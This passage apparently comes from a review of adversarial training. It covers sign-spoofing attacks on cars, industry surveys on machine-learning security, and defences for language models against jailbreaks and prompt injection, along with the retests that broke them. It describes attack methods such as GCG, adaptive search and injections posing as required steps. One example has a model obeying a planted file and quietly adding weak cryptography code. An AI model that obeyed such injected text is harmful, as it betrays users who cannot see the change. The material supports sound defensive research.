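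That is a high rate for an attack designed without access to the cars' models, but the tests took place on one sunny afternoon and measured only what appeared on the display. The researchers also report unnecessary emergency stops, but these happened in a simulator. The pictures were not especially inconspicuous either. Although only 21% of the 121 people surveyed thought they showed a real sign, just 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

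In the researchers' outdoor tests at night, their false stop sign fooled a research detector in 47.8% of cases, but they conclude that a system with spatial memorization could still register the sign on every approach.

When a car remembers the signs it has detected, that memory protects it against attacks that hide signs but exposes it to attacks that create false ones, however its maker trained the network. Attack success rates from academic studies are therefore a poor guide to the risk in a product, and can overstate or understate it. For the same reason, whether a car withstands a sticker attack is not evidence of whether adversarial training works.

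### Whether car makers use adversarial training

Companies disclose little about how they train these systems, so some may use adversarial training without announcing it. The public statements closest to such an announcement are vague or describe something else. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handled the altered signs, but McAfee did not explain how in its account. A different network, more varied training images or a better camera could each have produced that result.

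According to a company statement in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone but would also use sources such as crowdsourced maps. If the map gives a limit of 35, the car has reason to reject a camera reading of 85, even if the network is still as easy to fool.

The only information about Tesla is an outside guess by Tencent Keen Security Lab, which suspected that Autopilot recognised altered lane markings so well because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered ones. Even if that is right, the training used examples of ordinary wear, not changes found by searching for what fools the model. The lab also wondered whether a system so good at recognising poor markings might accept a few stickers as a lane, so it tried the fake-lane attack.

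Bosch, a German supplier of cameras and sensors, has worked on the problem. iHLS's *Stop Sign to Autonomous Vehicle* describes a method that analyses an object from two perspectives and compares the results. This is a consistency check rather than adversarial training, and iHLS presents it as research into countermeasures. TechHQ's *How Bosch is trying to solve ‘low tech’ autonomous vehicle threats* also reports on the company's efforts.

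Outsiders have tried adversarial training on a production system. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a widely used detector to find stop signs under attack. They also retrained the model in openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company Comma.ai, which estimates the distance to the car ahead. The stop-sign results depended heavily on which attacks the training included:

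| Attack on the stop-sign detector | Signs found, original model | Signs found, trained on sticker attack | Signs found, trained on four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 63.1% | 54.5% | 96.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 61.0% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| Auto-PGD (a multi-step attack) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Stickers, using the 2017 method | 83.8% | not reported | 89.0% |

Training on stickers alone gave no protection against the other attacks, much as training on one malware attack often failed against another. Training on all four helped the detector find more signs in every case. However, its average precision, which also accounts for false detections, fell from 89.0% to 82.0% under the sticker attack.

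For openpilot's model, training on the same mixture of attacks reduced the average error under Auto-PGD from 34 metres to 6 when the car ahead was within 20 metres. Chen and colleagues warn that the training harmed accuracy at long range, but the evidence for a general loss is weak. The average error reached 43 metres in a single test, which used random noise with the car ahead 60 to 80 metres away. Under the other three attacks, the error at that distance was below 1.5 metres, less than before the training.

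The gains were also measured on a static test. Chen and colleagues drew the mixed model's training and test images from the same pool of attacks and did not report running new attacks against the retrained models.

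## Why most companies do not use it

Car makers may be keeping their training methods secret, but many other companies probably do not use adversarial training at all. In interviews and surveys, most people who build machine-learning systems described few or no defences against attacks on their models. The researchers asked about adversarial examples as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. A company that defends against none of these does not use adversarial training.

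### What companies told researchers

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28). Only five had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Most of the sample came from fields such as cybersecurity, banking and healthcare, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

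For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine-learning models, and only one had put a defence in place. But many built models to forecast sales or predict property prices, and going without a defence may be sensible for some of those models.

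*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. Twenty-four said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning. Three of the five involved altered inputs. One concerned job applicants who tailored their applications to the software, and the other two concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for a robustness toolkit, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in such attacks.

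Bieringer and colleagues had earlier interviewed 15 practitioners and, according to Grosse and colleagues, found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of change, but it could hardly have detected any. The researchers gave 12 professionals a ten-minute survey and tried out two hacking exercises on 15 students. They recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so some of the answers may be years older than the paper. The professionals and students mostly answered different questions, which limits how well the two groups can be compared.

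Among 12 professionals, those with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference, but so small a sample is only weak evidence. When asked which attack on neural networks seemed most likely, five of eight chose poisoning and two chose altered inputs. Kumar and colleagues found a similar order in 2020, when ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most and two named adversarial examples.

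Nobody seems to have surveyed comparable companies twice with the same questions. Most of the evidence also predates the wide use of chat assistants, so it is a poor guide to companies that now build products on language models.

### The barriers they describe

Many practitioners do not see altered inputs as a threat. When Grosse and colleagues asked why, 11 respondents said an attacker could not reach the data, 10 said the attack did not fit their use of the model, and 7 doubted that anyone would bother. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that such attacks looked "futuristic" next to malware and fraudulent emails. People at IT security companies rated altered inputs as more relevant than other respondents did, which fits the early use of defences in malware and spam filters.

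Some of this confidence is misplaced. One person Mink and colleagues interviewed worked for a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet. This person thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples, but sending altered inputs through the public interface could be enough.

Responsibility for securing models is also unclear. "It's not my problem, actually," said one engineer, who considered it the security programmer's job. Another practitioner, whose team had never worked on a project with the security team, described that team as living in a different world. Some security staff in the Microsoft interviews assumed in turn that popular machine-learning libraries were secure by default, or that their cloud provider would supply robust models.

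None of the 21 people interviewed in 2023 knew of a ready-made defensive tool, though many said they would look for one if they had to defend a model. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had listed three free toolkits for testing models against attacks. The problem was therefore partly that people did not know what was available, although these toolkits only find weaknesses and do not fix them.

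Practitioners mostly mentioned deadlines and salaries as obstacles, rather than the extra computation that researchers measure. One said that projects left "no time nor energy" for defences. Another, who worked on military intelligence, estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and "millions of dollars a year".

People also worried about losing accuracy, though some would accept the loss if the threat were serious enough. One interviewee said a bank would not accept it, because less accurate predictions would lose it money. About two-thirds of the professionals Kakkad and colleagues surveyed expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. Hardly anyone in the interviews had tried a defence, so these were mostly expectations, but the accuracy losses in robust image classifiers suggest the worry is reasonable.

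Practitioners reported all of these barriers themselves. Mink and colleagues inferred others from what was missing in the interviews. For example, no interviewee had encountered the subject in workplace security training or an online course, and the researchers concluded that companies and universities give practitioners little reason to learn about it. They also argued that isolated teams cannot build a threat model for the whole system. Both inferences are plausible, but the interviews can't show that better training or closer collaboration between teams would lead companies to adopt defences. Some companies might learn about the attacks and still decide, correctly, that they have more urgent problems.

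### The case that attackers use simpler means

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) defends the practitioners' priorities, arguing that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks while researchers concentrate on attacks that hardly anyone uses. The six co-authors work in universities and industry, including at Meta and Norton.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports finding no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It also examines data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, a neural network that looks for web pages imitating well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

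Most of those phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. Yuan, Hao and colleagues later studied 100 of the pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), and they mention blurred logos and patterned backgrounds. Phishers can use these tricks without knowing anything about the network.

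A 2021 contest provides similar evidence. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. A real phisher might well prefer the quicker method, even though academic papers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries.

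The rest of a company's system can also make gradients hard for attackers to use. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers. The first layers block bulk attacks, and neural networks matter most in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system responds after a delay, and a spammer may not be able to tell which layer made the decision. This can make it hard for an attacker to collect the model's answers, which are needed to estimate a gradient this way.

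The phishing case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who computed gradients could keep adjusting a page until the detector confidently classified it as safe, and the experts would never have seen it. This objection holds even though Yuan and colleagues, who include Apruzzese, call the 9,000 pages "false negatives", meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. That label would allow for confident mistakes, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe the pages as close to the detector's decision boundary.

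Weak detection could also explain why incident records are empty. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and the researchers warn that known cases may understate the true number. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. Without monitoring, a lack of reports is very little evidence that attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients after all, and call for forensic methods that could reveal it.

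*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that watch computer networks for intruders. It says that most defences against gradient-based attacks in that field require a lot of resources for little benefit. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real attacks, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

The evidence that attackers use simple tricks is stronger than the evidence that they don't use more advanced methods. When experts examined real attacks by hand, they found that simple tricks were common and gave a commercial detector trouble. An attacker has little reason to put effort into a better method while the simple tricks work. That could change if companies blocked those tricks, or if software made the better method just as easy.

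Even if the argument is right, it counts more against training on gradient-based attacks than against adversarial training in general. Yuan and colleagues built a phishing detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, then got past it with changes such as adding a row of images at the bottom of the page or replacing the background. In a study with 470 people, three of their four kinds of change deceived users about as well as unaltered phishing pages did, while the fourth, added typing errors, was easier to notice. Simple attacks can therefore do harm, and a company could train on them, as Facebook did with its paid workers' messages.

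Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This conflicts with the research standard of testing against attackers who know the defence. Both positions make sense, because a researcher wants to know whether a defence can last, while a company may be satisfied if it stops most of this year's attacks. But spammers have long adapted to filters, so the company would have to keep testing.

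### More defence research or more engineering

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) makes one of the two main proposals for closing the gap between research and practice. It argues that academic incentives favour attacks, partly because breaking one system is easier than showing that a defence holds up against many attacks. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At the security conferences and journals in the sample, the ratio was 2.1 to 1.

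Overall, the reviews cover modestly more attack papers than defence papers, and the gap depends on which reviews are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, they covered 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. A single review of attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect supplied 172 of the attack papers and five of the defence papers. Without it, the totals would have been 615 and 558. A review of guaranteed defences had the opposite effect, adding 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers.

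Zhang also considers the opposing view, that plenty of defences exist and companies need help putting them into practice. The interviews mostly support this. Practitioners asked for software they could install, and several found research papers hard to understand or apply. One said that reproducing a paper's results was "never straightforward". More papers of the same kind would not help them much. But reducing the accuracy that models lose through adversarial training is still partly a research problem, because making the method easier to use does not make the models more accurate.

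In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) question whether training a better model is the right first step. Evtimov, who had worked on the stop-sign stickers in 2017, and colleagues at Microsoft Research had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users and looked for ways to attack them. They concluded that defences built into the model had not substantially improved security in practice, because real attackers do not limit themselves to the small changes those defences assume.

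Many of the weaknesses they found came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In some cases, one model failed to reject an invalid input and passed it to others that weren't designed to handle it. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these faults.

They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 attempts, but only a 10% chance in five. A limit of five attempts would cut the attacker's chances by about nine-tenths without changing the model. The benefit would be smaller if the attacker could open new accounts or practise on a similar model elsewhere.

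The same team also suggests comparing several kinds of input and treating sudden changes between video frames as a possible sign of attack. The aim is to make an attack more trouble than it is worth, which is how security engineers usually judge ordinary software. Adversarial training can help, but a company with little money for security might reasonably begin with limits on queries and checks on inputs, which need less specialist knowledge and do not require retraining the model.

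### What rules and standards ask

Legal requirements could push companies to defend against adversarial examples, even though attacks so far have not. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It lists adversarial examples, along with poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, among the threats that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Those measures can prevent, detect or respond to attacks. The article does not require adversarial training, so a company could try to comply through monitoring and access controls instead.

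The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary spam filters are not on it, and the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-approval law. Article 15 therefore probably does not apply directly to most products that researchers have publicly attacked.

No company has to comply with the article yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws is August 2028, so the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline expects the whole law to take effect that year. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of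 high-risk systems, so she would hardly welcome stricter rules on robustness.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary guide, AI 100-2, in 2025. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, it lists adversarial training among the few defences against altered inputs that have held up under testing. It also warns that these defences reduce accuracy and require more computation, and that mathematical results show limits on what some common defences can achieve. The guide gives companies a shared vocabulary and a list of trade-offs, but no method that fully solves the problem.

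A legal duty might still change behaviour, because several practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned about security only when an employer or client required it. One took security courses to reassure "the big clients". None of those courses covered attacks on models, and the interviewees doubted that clients knew enough to ask about them. From December 2027, European customers buying a high-risk system will have a legal reason to ask.

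## University defences for language models and how they fared when retested

Most of those interviews and surveys predate the wide use of chat assistants, which anyone who can write can try to attack. Since 2024, university researchers have published training methods to protect the language models behind these assistants, some against jailbreaks and others against indirect prompt injection. Several of these methods looked close to perfect until other researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

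### Why text attacks are slow to find

PGD requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but text is made of discrete tokens. Following the gradient from "cat" may lead to a point that matches no word, so the attacker has to test real tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token passages, far too many to check.

The best-known gradient-based attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to pick promising tokens, which it then tests on the model. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) reported in *HarmBench* that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. Several of the defences below use a training set of about 19,000 examples. Attacking each example once at that speed would take one processor almost nine months, and the attacks would start going out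 of date as soon as training changed the weights.

### Training against jailbreaks

*HarmBench* is mainly a benchmark, with 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and models. It also introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training that saves time by building on earlier attacks instead of starting each one from scratch. The program keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step it draws eight, improves each with five rounds of search against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Over 500 training steps, this takes 20,000 rounds of search, about as many as 40 complete GCG attacks. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea of reusing attacks from Shafahi and colleagues' work on low-compute adversarial training for image classifiers.

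The weight update reduces this loss:

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the attacked prompt, *t* is the harmful text the attacker wants, and *f* is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful text, and the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal. A further term, computed on ordinary conversations, is meant to keep the model useful.

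GCG succeeded against the resulting model, R2D2, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size with ordinary safety training. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as using a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent English. On average across all the attacks, R2D2 ranked behind two Llama 2 models. Malware detectors had shown the same weakness after training on one kind of attack.

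R2D2 also refused too many requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, noticed that earlier tests had used the model's chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. They used the format for both and wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. R2D2 had partly learned to react to the grammar and often refused harmless requests.

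Xhonneux and colleagues' method attacks embeddings instead of searching for words. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. An attacker inside the program can shift those numbers by any amount, so ordinary gradient steps work again. The researchers used ten steps per attack and limited the shift to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The whole training took about 1/299 of the computation that R2D2 needed.

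Microsoft's SMART and ALUM had used similar shifts to raise accuracy. Training on such shifts also helped defend five small models against text an attacker can type, which had not been obvious beforehand. It substantially reduced the success of GCG and of two attacks that write readable text. In the best cases no attack succeeded, though each test used only 40 harmful requests because the text attacks were slow to run.

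*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified linear version of the networks behind language models. It derives a bound on the error under text attacks, and this bound falls as the permitted shift in the embeddings grows. Real models are not linear, so the result makes the effect plausible but does not guarantee it.

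Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the shifts deeper in the network, to the activations of its hidden layers. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the attack Casper's group used did not aim at any particular harmful output, and the training sometimes made a model more likely to forget triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data. Researchers are still looking for versions of both approaches that are broader or need less computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the shifted embeddings and takes a similar time to run.

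Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also act on internal activations. The training disrupts the activations that lead to a harmful answer, so that the model cannot continue the answer however the user phrased the request. Several of the inventors founded Gray Swan, an AI security company, which used the method in its Cygnet models, but this commercial use is little evidence of how well the method works.

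### StruQ and separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have the same fault as the early telephone network, because they receive the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. The telephone network carried its control signals on the voice line, where a tone of 2,600 hertz signalled to the switch that the caller had hung up. Some callers made this tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box to phone for free. Engineers eventually fixed the fault by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

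Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, have written a series of papers on this problem. In the first, StruQ, a small program puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that imitates those markers. The model is then trained to obey only the instruction field. Half of its training examples are ordinary. In the other half, the developers add an instruction from another example to the data, if there is any, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. The correct output is still the answer to the original instruction.

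This is supervised fine-tuning on attacks that nobody has searched for, and Chen and colleagues themselves distinguish it from traditional adversarial training. Their results show where the difference matters:

| Attack success rate | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
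| Attacks written by a language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Usefulness fell by at most about one percentage point. The attacks found by search worked better because they tailored the injected text to the user's task, which none of the training examples did. OpenAI later used the instruction hierarchy, a related scheme with more levels of trust, in GPT-4o mini.

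### SecAlign and the preference loss

StruQ trains the model to give the right answer without also training it to avoid the answer the injection asks for. For an image classifier with ten labels, this omission hardly matters, because raising the probability of "frog" lowers the combined probability of the other nine. But a language model has so many possible answers that making the right one more likely may barely reduce the chance that it obeys the injection.

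Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on pairs of answers. Suppose the user wants a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data contains the planted question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer, *y<sub>w</sub>*, is the function. The rejected answer, *y<sub>l</sub>*, is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Both come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything. The loss is that of direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train chat assistants on human preferences:

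$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d(y_w)-\beta\,d(y_l)\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input containing the injection, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training, and *d* is how much training has raised or lowered the log probability of an answer. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can drift from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 20 and leaves the other answer's unchanged, the bracket becomes 2 and the loss drops to 0.13.

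On two small chat models, the strongest attacks found by search succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that SecAlign would hold against attacks not yet invented. That was optimistic, because the main tests always injected the same command, to print a particular phrase, and always put it at the end of the data, where injections had also appeared in training. In a broader test of one of the models, a simple attack succeeded 6.5% of the time at the end of the data and 11.0% at the start.

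SecAlign also compares its method with the min-max objective. The method keeps the outer minimisation but replaces the inner maximisation with fixed attacks prepared before training. The paper estimates that running GCG during training would take thousands of processor hours, even for its small dataset.

### Meta-SecAlign, an open model

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a joint project between Berkeley and Meta, applied the method to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The original recipe made the model nearly useless as an assistant. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as file readers to carry out a user's tasks, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

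The cause was the position of the injections. SecAlign had always put them last, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an ordinary conversation is the user's request. In one case, a user asked for a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, and a model trained this way returned an empty answer. The new recipe puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also uses the model's own answers as training targets instead of those from an outdated model.

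| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Success of static attacks on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Success of GCG on text tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against static attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence that the defence works, because a model that does almost nothing will seldom do what an attacker wants. The jump to 84.5% is also misleading, because the undefended model often got stuck repeating its tool calls and the training happened to fix that. Three other models completed slightly fewer tasks after the same training.

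Meta and Berkeley released the model's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, which took the research closer to industry than most university defences get. However, the published evidence consists of benchmark scores, with no figures from a product in use, and the GCG attack still succeeded almost half the time.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a retest of 12 defences. Their attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They used gradient-based methods, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

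Three of the 12 defences rely on training. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ and circuit breakers in every case tested. The StruQ result is less of a reversal than it looks, because its own paper had reported that GCG worked more than half the time. Against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with an adaptive search.

The defences that did not retrain the model did little better. The attack success rate against two that only add wording to the prompt rose from about 1% to above 95%. Of four separate programs that scan for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider such scanners useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a subset of scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together,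 succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained models with the early history of image classifiers, when training on weak or precomputed attacks also gave protection that soon broke. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks during the process has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. This explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which were trained on fixed attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not include R2D2 or training on shifted embeddings, which both search for attacks during training, so the retest is not evidence against either method.

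### How realistic the attackers were

The attackers in these tests had advantages that real ones may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power. They tested whether each defence works at all, and they state that they did not study how hard any of them is to break. The SecAlign paper notes that real attackers typically cannot inspect a model's weights. Tests of prompt injection also tend to assume that the attacker knows the user's exact request, but someone who hides text in a web page usually has to guess it.

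The objection about access counts against GCG, which needs the model's gradient, but much less against the search that broke Meta-SecAlign, which works without it. An attacker can also practise in private, either on published weights or through an ordinary account with the company that runs the assistant, and then use whatever worked. Not knowing the user's request is still a handicap, and the tests do not measure how large it is.

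Cost is a weaker objection to this kind of testing than it was. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the search used in the 2025 retest, with cheaper language models as the attacker and the judge. Running up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios costs less than $200, or about $2.50 per scenario.

### Feedback on each token

Two defences from Berkeley in 2026 responded to these failures. The earlier one is SecOPD (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), whose results under static and adaptive attacks differed widely in the tests by He and colleagues. *SecOPD* starts from the observation that a model often answers the user's question and then obeys the injection in a final sentence. A single score for the whole answer cannot show which part was wrong.

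SecOPD scores every token. The model in training writes an answer to the attacked input. A frozen copy then reads the clean input, without the injection, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens:

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t\mid\text{clean input},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\text{attacked input},z_{<t})$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *z<sub><t</sub>* is the part of the answer before it. If both models give a token a probability of 50%, its score is zero and nothing changes. If the model in training gives it 50% because of the injection and the copy gives it 0.1%, the score is about −6.2, and training makes that token less likely.

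The test used PISmith, which trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model and then allows it ten attempts per task. On Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded on 94.0% of tasks with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. With a defence trained by reinforcement learning using one score per answer, they succeeded on 61.2%. That defence also lowered average performance on ordinary tasks by about five points, while SecOPD did not lower it.

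Two months later, the Berkeley group ran the 2025 search against SecOPD on the same collection of text tasks, and it succeeded 86.7% of the time with 800 attempts for each task. In earlier tests on tasks that require tools, He and colleagues had measured 15% and 30% with about 250 attempts. The tests differ too much to rank the three results, but the 9.0% was clearly far below the worst case.

### Adversarial training against prompt injection

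The later defence, SecPO, searches for new attacks during training, as the image recipe does. For each training example:

1. A commercial language model proposes eight versions of an injection.
2. The model in training responds to all eight.
3. A second commercial model judges how far each response went towards obeying the injection, and the program keeps the most successful version.
4. The program repeats this 30 times, using the judge's comments to improve the next proposals.
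5. The weight update uses the best of the 240 attempts.

Over the whole dataset, this comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Because the program sends queries for many examples in parallel, training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. Searches of this kind now look practical for producing thousands of training attacks, at least for a model of this size, although He and colleagues call them impractical.

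Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. SecAlign's formula holds the model close to its undefended copy on inputs that contain an injection, which are exactly the inputs on which that copy misbehaves. SecPO changes only *d*, which now compares the model's behaviour on the injected input with the copy's behaviour on the clean version:

$$d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

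For any one example, the new formula adjusts the weights in the same direction as the old one. Only the size of the adjustment differs, and it is largest for examples where the injection most strongly swayed the original model.

The tests used attack methods that had played no part in the training. They separate the effects of the two changes:

| Attack success rate on text tasks | Meta-SecAlign | Plus searched attacks | Plus searched attacks and new loss |
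|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, search with 800 attempts | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith with 10 attempts | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, search with 800 attempts | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith with 10 attempts | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The Qwen results complicate the lesson that Nasr and colleagues drew. To save computation, the Berkeley group trained Qwen on stored attacks that the program had found against Llama, so the attacks stayed fixed while Qwen trained. With the old loss, the search still succeeded 60.9% of the time after this training, but with the new loss, the stored attacks protected Qwen nearly as well as fresh attacks had protected Llama. Using strong attacks in training may matter more than using fresh ones, though two models are too few to settle it.

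On AgentDojo, the 800-attempt search succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended Qwen, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Companies rarely publish such like-for-like comparisons for their own models. The share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed rose only slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. He and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 10% for PIPETTE on the same benchmark. SecPO's protection also extended to instructions hidden in images, which its training had not included.

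SecPO's developers also ran the tests, and 8.8% of 80 scenarios is only seven successful attacks. All of these defences also assume that the software around the model correctly labels which text is trustworthy. The biggest gap in the evidence is that the published tests rely on automated attackers. In the 2025 retest, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the automated search failed. Nobody has yet reported a comparable human contest against SecPO.

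Even a defence that sometimes fails can make attacks more expensive. With SecPO, the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That average comes from seven cases and leaves out what the attacker spent on failed attacks, so the true increase is probably larger. But Chen and colleagues measured it with an expensive attacking model. A full search with the cheaper models costs about $2.50 per scenario, and if those models attack nearly as well, the falling price of attacks has already offset the increase.

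The attacks that still work tend to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one, a user asked the model to repair a software environment, and a file in the project contained the claim that the tests would pass only if the model also added a piece of code with weak cryptography. The model repaired the environment and added the code. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong. SecPO trains a model to ignore injected text entirely. Chen and colleagues say that teaching a model to follow an instruction in a document only when the user would have authorised it is still an open problem.

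## Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

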